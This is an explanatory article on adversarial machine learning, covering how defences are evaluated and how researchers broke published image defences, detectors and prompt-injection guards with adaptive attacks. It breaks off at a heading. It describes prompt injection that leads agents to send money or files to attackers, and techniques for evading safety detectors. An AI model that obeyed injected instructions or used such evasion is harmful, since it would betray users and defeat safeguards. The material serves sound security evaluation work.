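# The Attack and Defence Cycle in Adversarial Machine Learning, and Why Tests on Clean and Attacked Inputs Miss Adaptive Attackers

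## How defences are tested and what an adaptive attacker is

Adversarial machine learning is the field of computer security that studies attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. The attacks exploit the fact that these systems learn their behaviour from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions well-known cases from computer vision in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and made classifiers read stop signs as speed limit signs. An attacker can tamper with the data a model learns from, or change only the inputs the trained model receives. The best-documented contest between attackers and defenders is over changed inputs.

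An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey by Biggio and Roli, traces the idea to 2004 work on spam filters, which showed that a few chosen changes to an email could get it past a simple filter and leave the message readable. The subject grew much larger after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the same weakness in deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the change to an image that most increased the network's error, and found that a barely perceptible change was enough to make the network misclassify it. The same change often fooled a second network trained on different data, so an attacker can sometimes prepare an attack on one model and use it on another.

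This still works on current systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues ran a standard attack on publicly available image models, then showed the resulting pictures to commercial models whose internals they could not see, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks meant to make models misidentify people or to evade content filters succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time across six models.

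### Threat models and perturbation budgets

A defence comes with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Without limits on the attacker, the problem is meaningless, since anyone can make a classifier answer "truck" by replacing a photograph of a dog with one of a truck. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without it nobody can say what result would prove the defence wrong. The threat model also determines which attacks count against the defence. An attack that needs larger changes than the defence is claimed to resist may be interesting, but it does not break the defence.

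For images, the limit on the attacker's changes is usually a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). The most common type limits the largest change to any single pixel value, known as the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, meaning the attacker may raise or lower each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers assume that such a small change never alters what the picture shows, so the correct answer stays the same.

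Other tasks need different limits. An attacker who disguises malware can change the file a great deal, as long as the program still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that pixel budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them as a well-defined place to start, because a model that fails under a small budget will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

### The usual results table

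In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini defines a defence as a neural network that is accurate on the test data and also resists adversarial examples. Papers usually report a measure of each property. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs the model handles correctly, and attacked accuracy is the share it still handles correctly after a particular attack has modified them. Papers include clean accuracy because a defence can increase resistance while reducing ordinary performance, which may make the model useless. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, describes these two numbers as the standard evaluation for a new robust model across the literature.

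The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Every row uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The first three rows come from the public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) describe in *RobustBench*, and the last is the most robust model in Bunzel's survey of the same leaderboard.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
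| WideResNet-70-16, March 2021 | 92.23% | 66.58% | Croce and colleagues |
| WideResNet-70-16, October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.88% | Croce and colleagues |
| WideResNet-106-16, March 2021 | 88.50% | 64.64% | Croce and colleagues |
| MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% | Bunzel |

Many papers label the second column "robust accuracy", but that term properly refers to a different quantity that researchers usually can't measure. Much of the trouble with these tables comes from confusing the two.

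Each row also describes the model at only one attack budget. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength, and they sketch two hypothetical classifiers whose curves cross. The one that is more accurate on clean inputs becomes the less accurate one as attacks get stronger, so a buyer who compared only their accuracy on clean inputs would choose the classifier that is worse under strong attack.

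### The same two numbers for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two main forms of attack on language models by who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in a web page, an email or a hotel review. A model that reads the text while doing a job for the user may follow those instructions, for example by sending money or private files to the attacker.

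In both cases, the threat model specifies where the attacker can place text and how much of the system the attacker can observe, instead of a pixel budget. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights and gradients, while one with black-box access can see only its outputs.

The table also changes, with usefulness on benign tasks replacing clean accuracy. The attack column normally gives the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attacker reaches the stated goal, so lower is better. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences for agents, meaning language models that can use tools such as email and banking software. One defence, PIGuard, is a classifier that screens incoming text for injected instructions. It reduced the success rate of the benchmark's built-in attack to 0.0% on every model tested. It also removed harmless text that the agents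 needed, which cut the share of ordinary tasks they completed by a quarter to a half.

### Robust accuracy is a worst case

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that no permitted change can make the model get wrong. Croce and colleagues give the formal definition. Let *f*(*x*) be the class the model assigns to input *x*, let *y* be the correct class, and let Δ be the set of all changes δ that the threat model allows. For a test set of *n* inputs,

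$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong. The minimum covers every permitted change, so an input scores 0 if even one of them makes the model wrong.

An attack does not look at every permitted change. It picks one for each input, say δᵢ, and the tester checks whether the model is still right. If the model is wrong, the input certainly does not count towards robust accuracy. If the model is right, all the tester has learned is that this particular change did no harm. In symbols,

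$$\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta_i)=y_i\big]\;\ge\;\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

for every input, and averaging both sides gives attacked accuracy ≥ robust accuracy. Attacked accuracy is therefore an upper bound. A better attack can push it down towards the true figure, and a poor attack leaves it too high. The two are equal only if the attack finds an error on every input where one exists.

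A tester cannot check every allowed change to an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 8 in either direction gives each value up to 17 settings, which makes about 10^3,780 possible images around a single photograph. No known method calculates robustness exactly and efficiently in all cases either, because for budgets of this kind the problem is NP-hard even for a network with one layer. Certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee for a given budget, is a lower bound on the true robustness and is often far below it.

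Random sampling does not help much, because the inputs an attacker wants can be extremely rare. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail. Those odds do not apply to an attacker who searches for the failure on purpose.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to search for a harmful change to an image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the usual test. PGD keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, whereas ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

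1. Start from the original image *x* and move to a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would make the model more wrong.
3. Move every pixel value a small step, α, in the harmful direction.
4. If any value has now left the budget, bring it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the "projection".
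5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then check whether the model misclassifies the result.

As a formula, steps 2 to 4 are

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\Delta}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

where *xᵗ* is the image after *t* steps, *L* is the loss, θ stands for the model's weights, ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the image, and Π is the projection back into the permitted region. Take one pixel value of 100 with a budget of 8, so that anything from 92 to 108 is allowed. Suppose the random start is 105, the step is 2, and the gradient stays positive. The value goes to 107 and then to 109, which is too far, and the projection returns it to 108.

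Mądry and colleagues used the same procedure to build a defence. Their training objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

In adversarial training, PGD approximates the inner maximum by finding images with high loss, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on them. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks tried on it.

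Mądry and colleagues tested how reliably PGD finds the worst change by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated worse points might exist. Their conclusion also depends on the gradient being informative. Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the harmful inputs, which is called gradient masking. PGD then stalls, and the defence looks stronger than it is. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget generally need up to 100 or 1,000 steps to converge, so a tester who stops after a handful will also overstate the defence's strength.

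### Why the best attack must be chosen input by input

Testers often run several attacks, and how they combine the results matters. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 clean inputs correctly. Attacks A and B each make it fail on 30 of those 90, and 10 of these inputs are the same for both attacks.

| Group of inputs | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 10 |
| Broken by A only | 20 |
| Broken by B only | 20 |
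| Broken by both | 10 |
| Still correct under both | 40 |

An attacker who has both A and B can try each of them on every input and keep whichever works. Together the two attacks break 50 inputs, which lowers accuracy to 40%. A table with one line per attack would show 60% for each, and a reader could easily mistake that for the model's accuracy under attack. The combined figure can't be worked out from the two separate scores, because it depends on how many inputs both attacks break. It would be 60% if A and B broke the same 30 inputs, and 30% if they had none in common.

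Carlini and colleagues therefore ask testers to take the most damaging attack for each input before averaging. They add that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined result, so the gap will not always be as wide as in this example. The 40% is still an upper bound, because a third attack might break some of the remaining inputs.

### The publication cycle and the order of moves

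Research on attacks and defences tends to run through the same steps.

1. Researchers publish an attack that works on existing models.
2. Others design a defence, usually with that attack and its relatives in mind.
3. They measure clean accuracy and accuracy under the known attacks, and adjust the design until both columns look good.
4. They publish the defence, often with its code and trained weights. From this point it no longer changes.
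5. Someone studies the finished defence and builds an attack for it.
6. Attacked accuracy drops, the new attack joins the list of known ones, and the next group of designers starts from there.

The weak point is between steps 3 and 5, because the later attacker chooses an attack knowing the defence. Write *S*(*f*, *a*) for the share of inputs that defence *f* handles correctly under attack *a*. The designers choose *f* to make *S*(*f*, *a*₀) high, where *a*₀ is a known attack from the table. Once *f* is public, the attacker chooses *a* to make *S*(*f*, *a*) as low as possible. The attacker could always reuse *a*₀, so the new score cannot be higher than the published one, but the published score doesn't limit how much lower it can be. For example, a filter that deletes every message containing a string from a list of known attacks would score perfectly on that list but do nothing against the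 same requests in different words.

Ma and colleagues measured the difference for PIGuard, the filter with the 0.0% attack success rate. They gave a language model six attempts at rewriting each injection and told it only how often each version had worked. On agents running GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate rose to 28.0%. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes the same imbalance in jailbreaks, where the attacker learns from every failed attempt against a defence that does not change. In its tests, a guard that had kept a fixed attack's success rate near zero failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker could adapt.

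### Kerckhoffs's principle

The justification for letting the attacker study the defence comes from cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published rules for military ciphers, including that a cipher must remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system. Only the key should need to be secret, because an army can quickly replace a stolen key but not a cipher that all its units use.

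Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning. They argue that a defender may keep something secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. A single random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one. The design of the defence does not qualify either, since it is hard to change and tends to leak. Testing with full knowledge also has a practical advantage, because a defence that survives an attacker who knows everything will survive one who knows less, while the reverse does not hold.

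Nasr and colleagues extend the reasoning to computing power. They give the attacker plenty of it, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computation it takes to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours is nowhere near as secure as a cipher.

### Static, generic and adaptive attacks

Tests differ in how much of the attack is fixed before the defence exists. A static attack is fixed entirely in advance, and the tester runs a stored set of altered images or hostile prompts through the defended model. The attack is still static if part of the set is held back during development, and Carlini warns against treating this "hold out" set as an adaptive attack.

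A generic optimised attack is a published search method that the tester runs on the new defence without modification. Examples are PGD with its default settings and, for language models, GCG, a gradient-guided search for a short string to add to a prompt, which usually takes 500 steps with 512 queries each. Such a method adjusts its inputs to the model being tested, so it is a harder test than a stored list of attacks. But its inventors tuned it on earlier models, and a new defence may make it fail for reasons that have little to do with safety.

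An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of the defence or feedback from it, and is limited only by the threat model. An attacker who knows the defence might read its code, find the component it relies on, and write a new loss function to target that component. Feedback can provide much less information. In AutoDojo, the attacker did not know which defence was in place and saw only which attacks succeeded.

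Authors do not always use "adaptive" this strictly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-attacked thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and found that papers often reused an "adaptive" attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without considering what the new defence required. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) presents a detector for unsafe prompts and includes a test that its authors call adaptive. The attack in that test targeted only the model's tendency to refuse and ignored the detector's score, so by the definition above it was generic. It got harmful answers on 49 of 50 requests to one model and 47 of 50 to another, and the detector flagged none of them. As the authors point out, an attacker who also targeted the detector should do at least as well.

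Adaptive results also need careful reading, partly because the attacks are resource-intensive. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares several defences with low attack success rates in static tests and finds adaptive attack success rates of up to 50.0%. The static tests cover 420 cases, while the adaptive tests cover 40 drawn from cases already known to be vulnerable, so the difference in rates reflects both a better attack and easier targets.

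Even a careful adaptive attack gives only an upper bound on a defence's robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker has to find only one attack that works, while the defender has to show that none exists.

### Reactive and proactive arms races

The same contest has gone on outside research papers for decades, and Biggio and Roli illustrate it with spam. Filters learned to recognise words typical of spam, so spammers misspelled those words and added harmless words to their messages. In 2005 spammers began putting the text inside images. Filter designers responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that reads text in pictures, and spammers added random noise to the pictures to defeat the text-reading software. The designers then trained classifiers on the visual features of the images.

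In what Biggio and Roli call a reactive arms race, the attacker analyses the defence and devises an attack, then the designer analyses the attack and develops a countermeasure. Each side learns only from what the other has already done, so the designer remains exposed to new attacks. They recommend a proactive race, in which the designer models the attacker, simulates the attack, measures the damage, adds a countermeasure if the damage is serious, and repeats the process before releasing the system.

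An adaptive evaluation in a defence paper is a small proactive race of this sort. It is difficult because the people who built the defence must now try hard to break it. Carlini and colleagues observe that after so much work it is easy to believe a defence is sound, especially when the first attacks fail. They say these attacks very often fail because the testers made a correctable mistake in applying them.

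## Expert re-attacks on published image defences

In a re-attack study, researchers try to break defences that others have published. These studies are the oldest systematic evidence on the attack and defence cycle, and they also show why particular defences failed. The attackers generally keep to the designers' perturbation budget if one was stated, so a successful attack directly contradicts the published claim.

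### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). The last layer of a classifier, the softmax, turns raw scores called logits into probabilities. Defensive distillation divides the logits by a constant *T*, the temperature, during training:

$$\text{softmax}(z,T)_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

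The designers train a network at a high temperature *T* and record the probabilities it outputs for each training image. They then train a second network with the same architecture, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities. They set *T* back to 1 when they put the second network into use.

The designers tested the defence with an attack that changes a small number of pixels, at most 112, by a large amount. For each of 100 images, they tried to make the model predict each of the nine wrong classes. At *T* = 100, the attack success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.37 percentage points. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method, an attack that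 takes a single step in the direction of the gradient's sign.

The first break came in the same month. Carlini and Wagner (2016) noticed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a network trained at *T* = 100 learns to make its logits about 100 times larger, which cancels out the division by *T*. At *T* = 1 the logits are no longer scaled down. Their average total size was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one.

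If an ordinary network scores the correct class 5 points above a wrong one, the wrong class has a probability just under 1%. With a lead of 500 points, its probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores it as zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so the attack can't use it to work out how to change the image. The designers had themselves found that distillation could shrink the gradients by factors of up to 10³⁰, but they took this to mean that the network had become less sensitive to changes in the input.

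Carlini and Wagner made three small changes to the old attack, including dividing the logits by the temperature *T* again before computing the gradient. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of the MNIST images against the distilled network and changed 36 pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on a network without distillation, though they note that this comparison is a little unfair because they had tuned the attack to the distilled network.

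Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, followed this with new attacks that succeeded on every image they tried, on distilled networks for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The best known of them, usually called the C&W attack, looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class *t*. It minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

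where *Z* stands for the logits, *c* sets the balance between a small change and a successful one, and κ sets how confident the wrong answer should be. The attack works on the logits directly, so it avoids the rounding problem. One puzzle remained, because dividing the logits by *T* did not restore the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner said they could not explain why.

### Ten detectors

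By 2017 many researchers had stopped trying to classify adversarial images correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the ten methods in the first seven papers to propose detectors, varying how much the attacker knew. The weakest attacker did not know that a detector was in place, and the strongest knew its design and trained weights.

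Several detectors did badly even against the weakest attacker. One, which used the classifier's inner layers to detect attacks, caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Against the C&W attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

Another detector added an extra class to the classifier, reserved for adversarial images. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of the images that Carlini and Wagner's C&W attack generated on an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the defended network, and it succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger than on the undefended network.

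Where the detector was a separate network, they merged it with the classifier into a single function:

$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases}Z_F(x)_i & \text{for the } N \text{ ordinary classes}\\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{for an extra class, "adversarial"}\end{cases}$$

Here *Z_F* gives the classifier's logits, and *Z_D* is positive when the detector flags the image. A positive *Z_D* makes the extra class the largest entry, so *G* outputs "adversarial". Otherwise *G* outputs the classifier's usual class. An image that *G* puts in a wrong ordinary class therefore fools both networks, and the C&W attack can search for such an image by treating *G* as a single classifier. The attack succeeded on every image against a detector of that kind.

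Carlini and Wagner also tested a detector based on dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. The detector ran the network 30 times on each image and flagged the image if the answers varied too much. It caught 95% of ordinary C&W attacks on CIFAR-10. When Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and detector as before, the defence still caught 60% of attacks, and a tester might well have stopped there and wrongly concluded that it worked.

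Carlini and Wagner traced their attack's failure to its loss function. The detector computed its score from probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no value of the weight *c* balanced the loss terms properly. They then searched for images that many fixed random versions of the network would all misclassify, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. The changes on CIFAR-10 had to be about five times larger than on an undefended network, although people still could not see them. They considered this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

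Some detectors relied on artifacts of particular datasets. One used a statistical difference between natural and adversarial MNIST digits, which turned out to come from the image borders. These borders are almost always black in natural images, and the attacks had left faint marks there. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference on CIFAR-10, whose images don't have these borders.

Against tailored attacks, five of the ten detectors added no robustness and three added a little. The remaining two helped only on simple datasets.

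### Gradient masking in one number

Distillation was a case of gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues found the same problem in seven of nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when a defence's design necessarily causes it.

A classifier that takes a single number as input shows how this works. The defence rounds the input to the nearest 0.1, and the class changes when the rounded value is above 0.55. The input is 0.52 and the budget is 0.06, so the attacker can change the input to any value from 0.46 to 0.58.

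A defence that rounds inputs to one decimal place turns 0.52 into 0.5, which the model classifies correctly. Since 0.519 and 0.521 also round to 0.5, small changes to the input don't affect the loss, and the gradient is zero. PGD moves the input by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so an attack that starts at 0.52 stays there however many steps the tester allows. The tester then records the input as correctly classified, even though 0.58 is within the attack budget, rounds to 0.6 and changes the class.

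In this example, a random starting point would be above 0.55 about a quarter of the time. Random starts help little with an image, where thousands of values may have to move in the right directions together.

Athalye and colleagues get past the rounding with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. A gradient computation has a forward pass, which works out the model's output, and a backward pass, which multiplies together the slopes of all the components. If *g* is the rounding and *f* is the loss of the classifier behind it, the slope of the whole is the slope of *f* times the slope of *g*, and the slope of *g* is zero. BPDA keeps the real rounding on the forward pass. On the backward pass it uses a slope of 1 for *g*, because the rounded value is always close to the original:

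$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}}\;\approx\;\nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(\hat{x})}$$

If *f* has a slope of 1, the attack with a step size of 0.02 goes like this:

| Step | Input | After rounding | True gradient | Substitute gradient | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Correct |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Correct |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | Wrong |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | Wrong |

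The substitute gradient is inaccurate, but it points in a useful direction. If a component changes the image more than slightly, the attacker has to find a smooth function that resembles it. The attacker should also use the substitute only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it on the forward pass too, the attack became many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another.

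One of the ICLR defences, thermometer encoding, closely resembles the rounding example. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own attack. BPDA, with a smooth ramp in place of the encoding, reduced accuracy to 0% at the same budget.

### Averaging over randomness

Defences that make random choices cause a different problem. Each time the model runs, it draws new random values *r*, so a gradient computed for one draw may be wrong for the next. The attacker therefore needs an image that fools the model on average. Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, takes the average gradient over many draws:

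$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[f_r(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x f_r(x)\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x)$$

The attacker computes this average at every step and passes it to an attack such as PGD. More draws give a steadier direction but require more computation.

One ICLR defence enlarged each image by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a black frame. Its designers had tested an attack on a small fixed set of these patterns, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and dismissed an attack over a wider range of patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to carry out this wider attack and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten runs.

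Another defence randomly switched off parts of the network, and its designers had tested it only against an attack that took a single gradient step. An attack that averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

### What remained of the ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues examined all the accepted ICLR papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, rather than picking those that looked easy to break. They included one paper whose detector was not meant as a defence. Their attacks broke six of the nine methods completely and one partly. The table compares the published accuracy with the accuracy under the new attacks for six of them.

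| Defence | Images | Published accuracy under attack | After the re-attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |

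PixelDefend cleans up the input before classification, using a generative model that has learned what natural images look like. The clean-up runs through so many steps that its designers considered an attack on the whole system impractical. BPDA made the attack practical by skipping those steps on the backward pass. Defense-GAN, which also cleans up the input but with another kind of generative model, was only partly broken. The attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time on MNIST.

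Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence is masking gradients, which a reader can often check in the published results:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

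The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy against its white-box attack for a model that combined the encoding with adversarial training. Accuracy fell to 67% on images prepared on a different model, without any access to the defended one. An attacker with full access could have used those same images, so the model's robust accuracy could not have been 80%.

### k-Winners-Take-All, from claim to break

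After these results, designers might have been expected to treat missing gradients as a fault. Xiao and colleagues instead removed them on purpose in k-Winners-Take-All, a defence accepted at ICLR in 2020. It replaces the usual activation function in each layer of a network with one that keeps the *k* largest outputs and sets the others to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest outputs}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

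Suppose a layer produces 3.0, 2.9 and 0.5, and *k* is 1. The next layer receives 3.0, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image turns the first two outputs into 2.94 and 2.96, the next layer receives 0, 2.96 and 0. Jumps like this happen throughout the network, so the gradient at one point gives almost no information about what happens a short distance away.

The designers reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for an ordinary network with this change and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one, on CIFAR-10 with the usual budget of 8/255. Their gradient attacks ran for 20 to 40 steps without restarts. They also tried adversarial images made on a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, arguing that the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time and so usually cannot disprove a claim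 of 50% accuracy or lower.

Their own first attempt was PGD with 400 steps, ten times the original number. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images only by chance. They then plotted the loss for changes of up to 0.1% to a clean image and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. The gradient described only the slope within one flat stretch.

The attackers estimated the slope over a wider area by averaging the results of 20,000 random perturbations at each step, each about as large as the budget. This is similar to EOT, except that the attacker adds the randomness. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The attack needs about two million evaluations for each image, but the threat model did not limit computation. Adversarial training alone gives over 40% on the same type of network, so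 adding k-Winners-Take-All had made the adversarially trained network much weaker.

### Losses that reward the wrong thing

k-Winners-Take-All was one of the thirteen defences in the study by Tramèr and colleagues, and most of the others failed for less exotic reasons. Sometimes the attack in the original paper was maximising the wrong quantity. A loss function is consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect search can end on an image that the model classifies correctly.

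One of the defences had a separate detector for each class. It chose the class whose detector gave the highest score and rejected the image if that score was too low. The designers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 2. A change that adds 4 to every score raises the attack's objective from 2 to 6, but the correct class then scores 9 and is still chosen.

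Tramèr and colleagues maximised the gap between the score of one chosen wrong class and the highest score among the other classes, trying each wrong class in turn. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37% when the detection threshold was set to reject 5% of ordinary images. They had expected the defence to withstand their attacks, because its designers seemed to have tested it properly.

A detector called The Odds are Odd needed a different objective. It added noise to an image and checked whether the logits shifted in an unusual way. The C&W attack tends to produce images near the boundary between classes, where noise easily changes the answer, while PGD tends to produce images with abnormally high confidence. The detector could catch both. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image *xₜ* from another class and made the logits of the altered image match it, by minimising

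$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The resulting images had ordinary confidence. With EOT to handle the noise, the attack always fooled the classifier and cut the detection rate from a claimed 71.4% to 0%. The designers had also used EOT, but with the standard PGD loss, which still pushed the confidence too high.

### Attacks that skip part of the defence

In other cases, the designers tested their defence with attacks made against only part of the system. One defence compressed each image with a Fourier transform and rebuilt it before classification. The designers made adversarial images for the classifier without this step, then showed that compression removed the damage. This test was static because the attack did not account for the compression.

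One paper reported that a defence based on compressing images kept accuracy on MNIST above 75% when the attacker could change 55 pixels, although changing 25 can be enough to alter how a person reads the digit. Tramèr and colleagues reimplemented the compression so that they could compute its gradient, then attacked the compression and classifier together. Their median attack needed to change 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended model.

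Mixup Inference blended each input with other, randomly chosen images and averaged the model's predictions on the blends. To test it, the designers' code ran PGD several times and averaged the resulting images, but each image was a weak attack on its own. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every step of the attack, accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the underlying model scored without the defence.

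Attacks can also stop too soon. A defence called Ensemble Diversity combined several networks trained to disagree about the wrong classes, and nothing in its design masked gradients. Its designers had run PGD for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack bit by bit:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| As published | 48% |
| Step size three times larger | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
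| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second attack that works inwards from a misclassified image | 5% |
| Repeats of that attack on the remaining images | 0% |

Every number in the right-hand column is a valid measurement of the same model's accuracy under attack. A paper could have reported any of the first six as the model's robustness.

### More adaptive tests, and the limits of the count

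Tramèr and colleagues also found that adaptive tests had become more common across the re-attack studies. Almost none of the defences in the 2017 study had been published with one, compared with about a third in the 2018 study and nearly all in the 2020 study. All thirteen of the 2020 defences still lost a substantial part of their claimed robustness. For twelve of them, the researchers who proposed the defence confirmed the results.

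The attacks used only well-known techniques, so breaking the defences had not required better tools. In several cases, the designers had tested their own defence with an attack that was too complicated. One such attack combined four loss terms. Tramèr and colleagues beat that defence by searching along the line between the original image and a high-confidence adversarial one for a point that passed both of the defence's checks.

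All thirteen defences failed, but this result doesn't estimate how often published defences fail, because Tramèr and colleagues didn't choose them at random. They picked papers from three leading conferences, looked for a range of ideas, and left out defences they expected to fail in the same way as one already on the list. They say they reported every defence they selected, which rules out dropping the ones that held, but they may have chosen papers in which they already suspected a weakness. The ICLR 2018 study comes closest to a complete count, but it covers nine papers from one conference.

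The attackers were not a random sample either. Nicholas Carlini is an author of all the re-attack papers from 2016 to 2020 described here, and David Wagner is an author of all but the last. Their results are good evidence that skilled attackers with enough time could break these defences, but much weaker evidence of how long an ordinary attacker would need.

The defences described as "broken" also varied widely in how accurate they remained under attack. The accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All fell to almost zero, while the defence with one detector per class still reached 37%. Tramèr and colleagues say they aimed to test the original evaluations, and that some of the underlying ideas may still have value.

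### Diffusion-based purification

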